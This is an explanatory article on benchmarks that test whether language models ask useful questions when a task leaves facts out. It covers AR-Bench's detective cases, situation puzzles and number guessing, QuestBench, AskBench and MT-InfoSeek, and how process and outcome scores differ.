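# Testing Whether Language Models Ask Informative Questions When Information Is Missing

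## How a question-asking test works

A question-asking test measures how well a language model finds out facts that a task requires but does not state. The model receives the task and may question someone or something that has the missing information. After a limited number of questions, it has to give a final answer. Researchers build such tests because people seldom state everything a job requires. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dispatcher who asks for the day's delivery routes but forgets to mention that one driver has to be back by ten o'clock. The model can't work out that deadline from the request, however good it is at planning routes.

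Most tests of language models, such as mathematics problems and logic puzzles, give the model all the information it needs. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls solving such problems passive reasoning. In active reasoning, the model must first obtain missing information, as a travel agent must learn a client's budget, tastes and free dates before planning an itinerary. Skill at passive reasoning does not guarantee skill at active reasoning. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that they could often solve the complete version of a problem but still fail to pick, from a list, the one question that would have supplied the missing information.

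### The session

The model under test is the questioner. The answerer, which holds the missing facts, can be a short program, a second language model or a person. One question and its answer make a round. At the start, the test's makers give the questioner the task, the rules and any facts they choose to reveal, and they give the answerer the facts they held back. The questioner sees each answer before it chooses its next question, so a good second question may depend on the first answer. The session ends when the questioner stops asking or runs out of rounds and gives its final answer. The makers then compare that answer with the correct one, and in many recent tests they also score the questions.

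The limit on rounds varies widely between tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, capped most sessions at 10 rounds but let the questioner answer earlier, so they could also observe the failure of stopping too soon. Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, allowed 30 rounds of yes-or-no questions to find one city among 40. That limit is generous, since a player who halved the list with each question would need at most six.

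Ask2Decide, which Tang and colleagues published in November 2026, uses the same structure for a workplace task. The questioner receives a short brief, such as to plan the morning's rides with the shortest total distance, and records of addresses, time windows and vehicle capacities. The answerer, a person or a language model playing one, has a few notes about that day. For example, the return deadline for vehicle 1 is 11:40 in the records, but the deadline in one of the notes is 10:00. The answerer may send at most 15 messages. A separate judge with access to the complete problem scores the plan.

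The answerer in Ask2Decide replies only to questions about a specific object. For example, asking when vehicle 1 is due back reveals the hidden time. Without this rule, the questioner could get every note at once by asking whether there were any other constraints, and the test would measure little beyond whether it asked at all. The rule makes the test less realistic, because a real dispatcher might well answer such a general question.

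### Origins

Psychologists used this format with children long before anyone tried it on software. Frederic Mosher and Joan Rigney Hornsby turned the parlour game Twenty Questions into an experiment in "On asking questions" (1966), a chapter in Bruner, Olver and Greenfield's *Studies in cognitive growth*. In the game, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Children adapt their questions to achieve efficient search* (Ruggeri and Lombrozo, 2015) describes how Mosher and Hornsby sorted the children's questions. A hypothesis-scanning question tests a single candidate ("Is it the dog?"). A constraint-seeking question tests a feature that several candidates share ("Does it have four legs?"), so it can rule out many at once.

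Mosher and Hornsby also gave children aged 6 to 11 an open-ended version, in which a man's car leaves the road and hits a tree and the child has to find out why (the car skidded on a wet curve). Younger children tended to guess one cause after another, such as an animal in the road. Older children more often asked broad questions, such as whether the weather had anything to do with it. The researchers used the sorting scheme to grade the questions, regardless of whether the child found the cause.

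Search engine researchers study clarifying questions because two people who type "dinosaur" may want different pages, and a system that asks first can serve both. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi et al., 2019) introduced Qulac, a dataset of 198 search topics that covers 762 more specific needs. Crowd workers wrote more than 10,000 pairs of clarifying questions and answers in advance, so the system under test chose from a fixed set of questions and nobody had to answer them live. The test measured the quality of the search results after the system received the answer. With an ideal choice of a single question, the precision of the top result rose by more than 170%. However, a good question did not improve the score if the search engine failed to make use of it.

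Word games for language models followed in 2023. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) included Twenty Questions among its eight tasks for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful play. *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (2023) also used the game. LMRL Gym also contains Guess My City, where the questioner can ask open questions as well as yes-or-no ones, such as one about a favourite dish from the answerer's home town. A language model played the answerer in both games, which made it practical to run thousands of sessions. But the reward reflected the game as a whole and, as Pedrozo and colleagues point out, did not measure how much each question had contributed.

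### Missing facts and double meanings

A request can leave the answer open because it is ambiguous or because it is underspecified. A traveller's request for a flight "next Friday" is ambiguous, since some people mean the coming Friday and others the one after it, and either reading gives a complete date. If the traveller mentions no date, the words are clear but a fact is missing, so the request is underspecified. An underspecified task is one whose stated information leaves more than one possible answer.

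Li and colleagues say that ambiguity arises while the reader is turning the words into a problem, and underspecification arises once the problem is clear and the reader tries to solve it. In their example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the reader is asked how many she has now. The question is clear, but no one can answer it without the starting number. Underspecified tasks like this suit a test because a program can check whether the questioner asked for the right fact. Here the starting number settles the answer, and the number she ate does not. People interpret ambiguous wording differently, so it is much harder to name a question that everyone ought to ask.

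Benchmarks differ in how they use the terms "ambiguous" and "underspecified". *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) treats underspecified references to places and times as one of five kinds of ambiguity. Qulac labels its search topics "ambiguous" or "faceted", and "faceted" covers underspecified queries.

Huang and colleagues argue that a missing fact is easier to overlook than an ambiguity. The competing readings of an ambiguous request are there in its words, whereas an absent fact leaves no trace, and a model can silently fill in a plausible value and carry on. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), however, suggest in *LHAW* that deleting a fact entirely may make the gap easier to notice than replacing it with a vague phrase such as "the file". They made both kinds of change to complete office and programming tasks, and the vague phrases often led models to make confident wrong assumptions.

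Deleting information does not always make a task underspecified. Removing the ages from a request for all users between 18 and 34 leaves a valid request for all users. Other deletions leave gaps that a sensible reader fills correctly. Pu and colleagues therefore ran models several times on each shortened task and sorted the tasks into three groups: those where every run failed, those where the results varied, and those where the models reliably inferred the missing information. A question about a task in the last group only interrupts the user, because the model can already infer the answer.

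### One trip, four sessions

In a hypothetical test that looks only at the final answer, a traveller asks for a flight from Lisbon to Oslo, "the fastest one I can afford". The questioner can see four flights.

| Flight | Day | Duration | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Friday | 4 hours | €310 |
| B | Friday | 7 hours | €180 |
| C | Saturday | 4 hours | €240 |
| D | Saturday | 7 hours | €150 |

The traveller can fly only on Saturday and can spend up to €200, so the right booking is flight D. The request omits both facts, so any of the four flights could be correct. Knowing only the day would leave C and D, and knowing only the budget would leave B and D. The questioner needs both facts to identify D and has two rounds to ask for them.

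In the first session, the model asks which day the traveller wants to fly and how much the ticket may cost, then books D. In the second, it asks the same questions and gets the same answers, but loses track of the budget and books C, the faster Saturday flight. In the third, it asks whether the traveller prefers a window seat and whether they want a vegetarian meal, but neither answer helps it choose a flight. It books D because D is the cheapest on the list, and D happens to be the correct flight. In the fourth, it asks the same two irrelevant questions as in the third and books A.

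| Session | Questions | Booking | Outcome score | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day, budget | D | Right | 2 of 2 facts |
| 2 | Day, budget | C | Wrong | 2 of 2 facts |
| 3 | Seat, meal | D | Right | 0 of 2 facts |
| 4 | Seat, meal | A | Wrong | 0 of 2 facts |

An outcome score measures whether the final answer or the completed work is right. A process score separately measures the questions, or the information they brought in. Suppose that one model produced sessions 1 and 2 and another produced sessions 3 and 4, and that each has an outcome score of 50%. The first model found out everything it needed in both sessions but then made a mistake in one, while the second learned nothing useful in either and was right once by luck. Their process scores are 100% and zero. A developer who saw only the outcome scores couldn't tell that the first model needs help with using answers and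 the second with asking questions. A test of questioning needs both scores, because the process score alone gives sessions 1 and 2 the same mark even though the traveller in session 2 ended up with a ticket €40 over budget.

Lucky answers like the one in session 3 also occur in experiments. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave the model Qwen3-32B small tables with one decisive entry missing, and a tool that would have revealed the entry in a single call. In 64 such cases, the model gave 21 firm answers that the visible evidence did not support. Ten were wrong and eleven were right by accident, so counting only wrong answers would have missed more than half of the unsupported ones. The split was nearly even largely because Bronder paired every visible table with two hidden versions, one in which the model's answer would be correct and one in which it would not. The tasks were also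 artificial.

In tests that don't use artificial tables, background knowledge can make guesses succeed far more often. MediQ is a medical test in which a model is supposed to question a patient before choosing a diagnosis or treatment from a list. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking only the opening information from each case and didn't let it ask questions. It chose correctly in 58% to 69% of cases, depending on the collection, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full record. A respectable final score on MediQ is therefore weak evidence that a model asks good questions.

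Careful design can reduce the role of luck. Huang and colleagues reuse each problem with different hidden answers while keeping the opening information the same. Suppose the flight test were run once for each combination of the two travel days and a budget of €200 or €350. Each of the four flights would be right exactly once, so a questioner that always booked D would score 25%. This would address the problem of luck in session 3, but an outcome score would still record sessions 2 and 4 as identical failures.

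Researchers compute process scores in three main ways. The first is to prepare a list of key questions, each covering one part of the hidden solution, and count how many the session has answered, as Zhou and colleagues do in their benchmark AR-Bench. The second is to work out a sufficient set, meaning a set of missing facts that together leave only one possible answer, and check whether the information obtained by the end determines the answer, regardless of what the model then says. Huang and colleagues call this condition final sufficiency. The third is to measure information gain, which is the drop in uncertainty from one round, measured in bits. For example, if four flights are equally likely and learning the day of travel narrows them to two, the gain is one bit.

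## Scoring questions against a prepared list

The makers of a question-asking test know the hidden solution, so they can list in advance the key questions that a good questioner should get answered. AR-Bench, which Zhou and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, uses such lists. The scores depend heavily on which questions the makers list.

### The three tasks in AR-Bench

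In a detective case, the questioner must identify the murderer among five suspects. The questioner starts with a short file describing the victim, the place, the weapon and each suspect. Each round, it asks one suspect one question and gets a one-sentence reply. Each suspect has a story and a role to play. One man, asked who else was in the library, starts worrying about his unfed cat. Another suspect knows nothing about the crime but is instructed to make the detective suspect her.

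A situation puzzle is a short, strange story that the questioner has to explain. The questioner may ask only yes-or-no questions, and the answerer replies "yes", "no" or "unknown". In one puzzle, a family receives a letter from a man who was declared dead and buried months earlier. The explanation is that he faked his death to escape criminal rivals and was living on a remote island.

The third task is a code-breaking game. The secret is a number with four different digits, which allows 5,040 possibilities. Each guess is a question, and the reply gives how many digits are in the right place and how many occur in the secret but in a different place.

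All three tasks run for 25 rounds. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, plays the suspects and referees the situation puzzles, while a short program answers the number guesses. The collection has 6,040 puzzles, and the test set consists of 100 of each kind.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the detective cases and the situation puzzles. For each detective case, it first outlined a murderer with a motive, an opportunity and access to the weapon, and innocent suspects who each lacked at least one of the three. It then added supporting facts and testimony and turned them into a first-person account of the day for each suspect. For each situation puzzle, it started with one paradoxical sentence, wrote one or two questions that the sentence raised, and invented a fact to answer each question. These facts raised further questions, so the story branched into a tree. The key questions come from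 the facts in these trees. Zhou and colleagues then checked the puzzles by hand for consistency.

### Counting the key questions

To compute the process score, Llama-3.1-405B reads the record of questions and replies so far and decides, for each key question, whether the record contains a valid answer. The score is the share of key questions that pass:

$$\text{Score}(Q, s_t) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|} \mathbb{1}[f(s_t, q_i) = 1]$$

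Here *Q* is the list, *q<sub>i</sub>* is one key question, *s<sub>t</sub>* is the record after round *t*, and *f* is the judge model's verdict, with 1 for a pass. If a puzzle has ten key questions and the judge finds answers to four of them in the record, the score is 40%. The questioner can use any wording, as long as the reply answers the key question.

A record that answers every key question contains the whole solution, but a questioner can often solve a case with far fewer answers, or come close to a full score without solving it. Suppose a detective case has exactly 15 key questions, asking whether each of five suspects had a motive, an opportunity and access to the weapon. A detective who knows that only the murderer has all three can solve the case by finding one missing element for each of the four innocent suspects. Those four answers give a process score of 27%. Another detective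 might learn 13 of the 15 facts, and so score 87%, but be unable to choose between two suspects who each have two elements confirmed and the third unknown.

Zhou and colleagues accept that any logically consistent explanation of a situation puzzle is valid, but the key questions for each puzzle all come from one story. A questioner that pursues a different explanation will get "no" or "unknown" as answers until it finds that story. This makes the task partly a test of guessing the story GPT-4o generated.

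The judge's verdicts also seem somewhat unstable. In a longer run with Llama-3.1-70B, the average score for detective cases fell from 56.2% at round 50 to 54.7% at round 60. The score should not fall, because each round only adds to the record of questions and answers. Either the judge gave different verdicts on the same evidence, or later replies contradicted earlier ones.

### A guess can be wrong and useful

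Number guessing has no key questions, so its process score measures how close the latest guess is to the secret number. A guess earns one point for each digit in the right place and half a point for each correct digit in the wrong place, and the total is divided by four. If the secret is 4271 and the guess is 4712, the 4 is in the right place and the 7, 1 and 2 are in the wrong places, so the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.625.

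Closeness is a poor measure of how much a guess reveals. A first guess of 5689 shares no digit with the secret, 4271, and scores 0, but the player learns from the reply that the secret uses only the other six digits. That leaves 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 possible numbers and rules out 93% of the original 5,040. A first guess of 4015 scores 0.375 because the 4 is in the right place and the 1 is in the wrong one, but it leaves 720 possible numbers, twice as many as 5689 does.

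The formula also rewards a model for repeating a guess, even though it learns nothing by doing so. A model that has three digits in place and repeats the same guess will score 0.75 in every later round. A random guess scores 25% on average, because each digit has a 1 in 10 chance of being right and in place, and a 3 in 10 chance of belonging in another position, which earns half credit. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest Llama model in the comparison, had a process score of 25.0% after five rounds and 28.6% after 25, so it barely beat chance.

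### What counts as a right answer

For number guessing, the outcome score is the percentage of secrets that the model guesses exactly right. The other two outcome scores are less straightforward.

In the detective cases, a model that picks a suspect at random is right 20% of the time. Two small models from Alibaba, Qwen-2.5-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 19% and 12%, so there is no sign that their questions helped them. GPT-4o scored 54%, the same result a model would get if it identified the murderer in 42.5% of cases and guessed at random in the rest.

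Some cases may also be easier to guess than the 20% chance level suggests. Zhou and colleagues print two in full, and in both, one of the five suspects is described in the opening file as having no direct involvement in the murder. A careful reader can rule her out before asking anything, which raises the chance level to 25%. In both cases, the murderer is the first suspect listed, an archaeologist called Evelyn who killed a historian called Jonathan with an antique brass candlestick. Two cases out of 500 prove little, but if many of the others are this similar, a model could learn who tends to be guilty without learning to ask better questions. That would fit the finding that training on example cases doubled Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 31% to 62% while its process score fell from 43.0% to 34.8%.

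For the situation puzzles, Zhou and colleagues use character-level F1 to compare the model's explanation with the official one. This measure is twice the number of characters the two texts share, divided by their combined length, so identical texts score 1. It ignores the order of the characters and therefore most of the meaning. For example, "The wife poisoned the guest" scores 1 when compared with "The guest poisoned the wife". In *BALAR*, Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) reran the detective cases and situation puzzles on open-weight models and rejected this measure because a text with its characters shuffled can still score 1.

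The measure can even score a wrong answer higher than a right one. If the official solution is "He faked his death" and only letters are counted, the correct answer "The funeral was a sham" scores 0.55, while the incorrect answer "He died of heart disease" scores 0.74. Short answers also score low because the official solutions are whole paragraphs. An answer a third as long as the solution cannot score above 0.5, however accurate it is. The situation-puzzle outcome scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model found the explanation.

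### The results of 2025

Zhou and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so their results don't cover newer models. The table gives outcome scores and, where they reported them, process scores after 25 rounds. All figures are percentages except the situation-puzzle outcomes, which are F1 scores multiplied by 100.

| Questioner | Detective: outcome | Detective: process | Situation puzzle: outcome | Situation puzzle: process | Number: outcome | Number: process |
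|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54 | 51.2 | 63 | 44.0 | 35 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62 | 44.0 | 41 | 40.8 | 6 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 43 | 45.5 | 55 | 39.4 | 12 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40 | 43.0 | 54 | 32.2 | 8 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 43.0 | 43 | 28.6 | 0 | 28.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 57 | – | 49 | – | 1 | – |
| Students | 80 | – | 67 | – | 100 | – |

GPT-4o had the highest process score on every task, but it asked only about half of the key questions in the detective cases and a smaller share in the situation puzzles. It found the secret number in 35% of games. That is a weak result for 25 guesses, since even the least informative reply to a first guess cuts the 5,040 possibilities to 1,440. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, found the number in only 1% of games.

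The two kinds of score don't always match. GPT-4o-mini named the murderer more often than GPT-4o, although its questions had covered less of the list. With only 100 cases, that eight-point gap could easily be chance. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B had the same process score in the detective cases, but the 8B model named the murderer in 31% of them and the 70B model in 40%.

Progress also slowed in later rounds. Averaged over all models, methods and tasks, the process score rose by 7.7 percentage points between rounds 5 and 10 but by only 2.5 between rounds 20 and 25. The shrinking number of unanswered key questions explains only part of this slowdown. In the detective cases, GPT-4o covered 23% of the key questions in its first five rounds and 24% of the remaining ones in the next five. In its last five rounds, it covered less than 5% of those still left.

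Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may cope badly with a long record of earlier questions. The printed transcripts also point to a simpler cause. In both detective cases, GPT-4o spends its first ten rounds going through the five suspects twice, mostly with questions that would suit almost any murder, such as where they were and how they got on with the victim. After that, progress depends on following up what the suspects have said, which is harder. Progress did not always slow, though. In number guessing, Llama-3.1-405B gained slightly more between rounds 20 and 25 than between rounds 5 and 10.

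Giving Llama-3.1-70B 100 rounds instead of 25 helped only up to a point. Its process score in the detective cases was 56.2% at round 50 and 56.7% at round 100. Over the same 50 rounds, the score rose from 35.6% to 41.0% in the situation puzzles and from 55.9% to 64.0% in number guessing. The outcome score rose from 8% to 18% in number guessing but barely changed in the situation puzzles. The effect on the detective outcome score is unclear because Zhou and colleagues give the 25-round result as 40% in one place and 55% in another. After 100 rounds it was 37%, lower than either.

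The human scores in the table come from undergraduates. Zhou and colleagues describe the human test as a demonstration, since a large study would have cost too much. The gap between students and models is clearest in number guessing, where the students found every secret and the outcome score is beyond dispute. In the situation puzzles, the students scored only four points more than GPT-4o, and Llama-3.1-70B matched them once its prompt included a few worked examples. Because character-level F1 measures how many characters an answer shares with the reference, these scores don't show that the models understood the puzzles as well as the students did.

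### Where the sessions went wrong

Zhou and colleagues also sorted the failed sessions of two models by type of error. One session can contain several errors, so the percentages for a task can add up to more than 100.

| Task | Error | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective cases | Asks about the wrong period of time | 10% | 31% |
| Detective cases | Overlooks evidence | 61% | 15% |
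| Situation puzzles | Overlooks evidence | 36% | 44% |
| Situation puzzles | Adds unsupported details to the solution | 90% | 72% |
| Number guessing | Misunderstands the feedback | 78% | 61% |
| Number guessing | Doesn't work out where a known digit belongs | 81% | 55% |

In many of these failures, the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it correctly, as when it misreads "two digits in the right place". Other failures come from the questions themselves. In a situation puzzle about a man who watches his double being executed, GPT-4o asked whether he had intended his twin brother to take the blame for the murder, and then asked nearly the same question again, whether he had framed his twin brother for it.

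One of the two printed detective cases shows how hard it can be to assign blame. Evelyn Carter killed Jonathan Reed in a library, but GPT-4o accuses Henry Collins. In round 10, the suspect instructed to sow confusion claims to have overheard a conversation about "the manuscript". GPT-4o then spends most of its remaining questions on manuscripts and Collins's nervousness. It never asks the librarian about Carter, although the librarian's story includes hearing Carter quarrel with Reed and seeing her leave upset.

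At least in this case, GPT-4o's apparent mistake about the timeline began with a mistake in the puzzle, so it is not simply a failure of questioning. The opening file says that the murder took place in the evening, but in Carter's hidden story she strikes Reed at 4:30 in the afternoon. Carter admits in round 6 that she argued with Reed and left at around 4:30. GPT-4o clears her because nothing places her at the scene at the time of the murder, which is sensible if the murder happened in the evening. It clears the librarian, who left at 5:30, for the same reason.

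The other printed case, which GPT-4o solved, complicates the advice to ask specific questions. Zhou and colleagues criticise vague questions such as whether a suspect noticed anything unusual. In round 12 of the solved case, GPT-4o asks a retired professor almost exactly that. He replies that he sensed tension between the murderer and the victim at lunch, and that he later saw the murderer go into the victim's study alone and leave the house in a hurry, visibly upset. A broad question can work well when the witness is willing to talk, but is a poor choice when the witness has reason to hold back.

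### Checklists for ordinary exam questions

Murder mysteries are laborious to write, even with a model's help. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (February 2026) produced prepared lists from existing exam questions instead. Their benchmark, AskBench, draws on four collections that cover mathematics, medicine, graduate-level science and general reasoning puzzles. A language model removes or blurs some details of a question and lists what it has taken out, and this list becomes the checklist.

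For example, one original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, and asks for the most likely diagnosis given his electrocardiogram (ECG). The shortened version mentions only a patient with chest pain and an ECG. The four items on the checklist are the patient's age, his medical history, the sudden onset of the pain and the details of the ECG.

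A second language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, then runs the session. It classifies each message from the questioner as a question or a final answer. It replies to questions as the user, revealing only what the questioner asked for. When it receives a final answer, it grades the answer and records which checklist items are still open. The questioner normally has three turns, and must use the last to give its final answer. Because the questioner may ask about several things in one message, AskBench mainly tests whether a model identifies what is missing. AR-Bench allows one question per round, so the order of questions matters more.

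Zhao and colleagues report three scores. The first, accuracy, is the outcome score. The second, coverage, is the share of sessions in which the model settled every checklist item before answering. Coverage is stricter than AR-Bench's process score, which would give a model 75% for settling three of four items, while coverage would give it no credit. The third score is the share of sessions in which the model kept asking questions after the checklist was complete. AR-Bench has no such score, but needless questions would soon annoy a real user.

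Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro answered 56.7% of the shortened questions correctly but completed the checklist in only 12.4% of sessions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 49.5% correctly and completed the checklist in 11.8% of sessions. Neither model ever asked too many questions, which is unsurprising because both seldom asked any. On complete questions from the same four collections, Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged about 93% and GPT-4.1 about 82%, so the missing details clearly affected accuracy.

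Still, in at least 44% of its sessions Gemini-2.5-Pro reached the right answer with checklist items unresolved. It may have guessed correctly, since many exam questions are multiple choice. The items may also have been unnecessary, because the checklist records what the first model removed, which isn't always what a solver needs. A doctor who sees a typical heart attack on an ECG can diagnose it without knowing that the patient has diabetes. When Zhao and colleagues audited 50 of the shortened questions, they judged 90% of the checklists complete and 88% objective, and found that some items did not determine the answer.

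The other half of AskBench keeps every detail in the question and adds false claims. In one example, the user confidently states that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion. The checklist for this half contains the errors the model has to correct. Gemini-2.5-Pro corrected all of them in 74.9% of sessions, far above its coverage for missing details. This supports the idea that models notice errors in a prompt more readily than missing details, although the two halves use different questions.

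In a stricter two-turn version, the first message must contain only a clarifying question. On the questions with false claims, Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy fell to 1%, because it answered in its first message in 387 of 400 sessions. But these questions contain everything needed to solve them, so a model that corrects the error and answers immediately has arguably done what the user wanted. The 1% therefore reflects the rule more than the model's ability to ask questions.

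### Situation puzzles without a list

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) also uses situation puzzles, but without key questions. Experienced puzzle solvers selected its 46 puzzles. In one, a schoolboy knocks a man down in the street and taunts him, and the man is delighted. The solution is that the boy had asked the man which class he was in, and the man, nearly 30, was pleased to be mistaken for a pupil.

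The questioner has 20 rounds, and in each one it can ask a yes-or-no question or propose a solution. The judge, xAI's Grok-4.1-fast, can also answer "both" when part of a question is true and part is false, or "irrelevant" when the question doesn't matter to the story. A wrong solution uses up a round but doesn't end the session. The only measure of success is whether the judge accepts a solution within the 20 rounds. This avoids character-level F1, but the result depends on the judge's verdict.

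Google's Gemini-3-flash solved the most puzzles, 14 of 46 (30.4%). GPT-5-mini solved 17.4%, DeepSeek-v3.2 solved 15.2% and Qwen3-max solved 4.3%. With so few puzzles, each one is worth more than two percentage points, and chance alone could shift the top score by ten points or more in either direction.

Yue and colleagues also had the six models propose a solution without asking any questions, and all of them scored 0%. This shows that the models hadn't memorised the puzzles and couldn't guess the solutions from the opening story, so the puzzles they solved later were solved with the help of the judge's replies. Extra rounds helped the better models most. Gemini-3-flash solved 17.4% of the puzzles with five rounds and 30.4% with 20, while Kimi-k2 and Qwen3-max gained little.

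The score does not record partial progress. In one published session, the puzzle's narrator has always slept between his two older brothers, and after one of them dies he kills the other. By round 16 the model had established that he was used to being squeezed from both sides and could no longer sleep. Its solution in round 17 was nearly complete, but the judge rejected it because it missed a gruesome detail about what he did with the body. The model found that detail in round 19 and solved the puzzle in round 20, the last one. If the session had ended a round earlier, the model would have scored the same as one that had discovered nothing. Scoring against a list of key questions would have given it credit for most of the solution by round 16.

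*Interactive Benchmarks* also includes a web design task in which the questioner really lacks information. It receives a brief description of a web page and has to reproduce the page in code. In each of 20 rounds, it submits a draft and asks one yes-or-no question about how to change it. All six models scored higher than in a single round without this exchange, but the gains were small. Grok-4.1-fast improved most, from 53.2 to 57.1 points, and Kimi-k2 improved by less than 0.2 points. One transcript suggests why the gains were small. Most of the model's questions tested a single guess, much like those of the younger children in Mosher and Hornsby's experiments, and only 6 of the 20 got a "yes". The model also asked twice about a "back to top" button and twice about a section for community rules.

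### Newer models on related tests

Tests from late 2026 provide some evidence about newer models, although their tasks differ from those in AR-Bench. *Query Your Way Out* (October 2026) introduced a game in which the questioner must identify a hidden concept over several rounds. Most open-weight reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek R1, did significantly worse than comparable models that answered without extended reasoning. QwQ-32B's 1% in number guessing may therefore reflect a problem that other reasoning models share.

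*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in November, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash. Five of its 27 datasets are interactive, and most of these involve medical diagnosis. A judge model labelled each question, test or tool call as relevant or irrelevant to the correct answer. The share of relevant steps fell as the sessions went on, as the slowdown in AR-Bench would suggest. The study turned off the models' extended reasoning, or minimized it where it could not be turned off, so the models may do better in normal use.

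Sessions that began with a relevant question were also more likely to end with a correct diagnosis. A good first question may help, but easy cases would produce the same pattern, since they make both the first question and the diagnosis easier to get right. This way of scoring also shares a problem with the number-guessing formula. A judge who already knows the diagnosis can easily mark a question as irrelevant, even though a doctor might ask it to rule out a dangerous alternative.

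## Scoring questions by whether they settle the answer

A prepared list of key questions reflects what the test's makers thought worth asking. For some tasks, a program can instead determine which questions are useful. The makers write the task as a constraint problem, and the program checks which missing facts would settle the answer, so no judge model has to decide whether a question was useful.

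### Tasks as constraint problems

A constraint problem consists of variables, rules that connect them, the values already known, and a target variable whose value is the answer. In the flight example, the variables are the day, the budget and the flight, which is the target. The rule is to take the fastest flight the traveller can afford on the right day.

A questioner can deduce some missing facts from the rules and shouldn't waste a question on them. Huang and colleagues give an example about an imaginary person called Alice, which includes these rules:

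- If Alice is smart, she is jittery.
- If Alice is jittery and worried, she is pleasant.
- If Alice is pleasant, she is worried.

The questioner knows that Alice is smart and has to find out whether she is pleasant. Asking whether she is jittery would be useless, because the answer already follows from the first rule. Asking whether she is worried would settle whether she is pleasant. If she is worried, she is pleasant by the second rule. If she isn't, she can't be pleasant, because by the third rule being pleasant would make her worried. Under these three rules, "worried" alone is a sufficient set.

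### One missing fact

QuestBench (Li et al., NeurIPS 2025) gives a model problems that each lack at most one fact needed to settle the answer. The model picks a question from a list, and the session ends without a reply to it. The score is the share of problems in which the model picked a question that would have settled the answer.

The logic problems are puzzles about Alice, typically with dozens of rules. In the planning problems, the questioner needs the shortest way to rearrange some blocks but doesn't know exactly how they are stacked. For example, if the goal is to put block b on block a, the questioner may have to ask whether block d is on b, because if it is, the plan would begin by lifting d off. Some planning problems need no question, and the right choice is to say so. The mathematics problems are school exercises with one number removed, written both as ordinary text and as equations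 by human annotators.

Li and colleagues ran their tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so the results are dated. The table gives the percentage of correct picks when the prompt contained no worked examples or instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Equations | Word problems | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 98 | 91 | 50 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 97 | 85 | 37 | 47 |
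| GPT-4o | 97 | 87 | 27 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 91 | 30 | 8 |

Mathematics was close to solved, but no model scored above 50% in logic or planning. Part of the gap comes from the longer lists in logic and planning, which contain many more wrong questions to pick. A mathematics problem has between three and four variables on average, compared with 38 for a logic problem and 46 for a planning problem. A simple search program that looked up to ten steps deep still found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason step by step first raised its planning score from 8% to 34%.

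To check whether the models were just bad at logic, Li and colleagues put a missing fact back and kept only the problems that the model could then solve. GPT-4o passed this filter on all 1,150 logic problems, yet it picked the right question in only 27% of them. But the filter was lenient, because many problems had several complete versions, one for each fact that would have settled the answer, and the model had to solve only one. Since the answer is always yes or no, a model that guessed at random on three versions would pass seven times out of eight.

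The models also rarely answered "not sure." In a set of planning problems, 42% lacked a fact needed to solve them, but GPT-4o gave that answer in only 0.7% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 4.6%.

### Several missing facts

When one fact is enough, the questioner never has to decide whether to keep asking. Huang and colleagues extended the method to up to four missing facts in MT-InfoSeek, a suite of 5,251 problems released in August 2026. It covers logic, mathematics, gene regulation and medicine, and includes a version of Twenty Questions.

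Their definitions start from Ω, the set of all complete situations that fit the rules and the known facts. The answer is known when every situation in Ω gives the same answer. A set of facts *S* that the questioner may ask about is sufficient if learning them makes the answer known, whatever their values. A minimal sufficient set is a sufficient set of the smallest possible size, and *k* is that size:

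$$k = \min\{\,|S| : S \text{ is sufficient}\,\}$$

A program can check whether three yes-or-no facts are sufficient to solve a logic problem. It goes through all eight combinations of answers, discards any that contradict the rules, and checks that each remaining combination determines whether the target is true or false. It then checks that no two facts would be enough.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a guessing game. The questioner knows that the hidden animal can swim, which leaves a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. The questioner may ask whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs or whether it has feathers. Some sharks lay eggs and others bear live young, so the table is for an egg-laying shark.

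| Animal | Gills | Lays eggs | Feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dolphin | No | No | No |
| Penguin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turtle | No | Yes | No |

No two of these facts are enough to distinguish all four animals. Gills and eggs don't separate the turtle from the penguin, gills and feathers don't separate the turtle from the dolphin, and eggs and feathers don't separate the turtle from the shark. The questioner needs all three facts to be sure of identifying the animal, whichever of the four it is, so *k* is 3.

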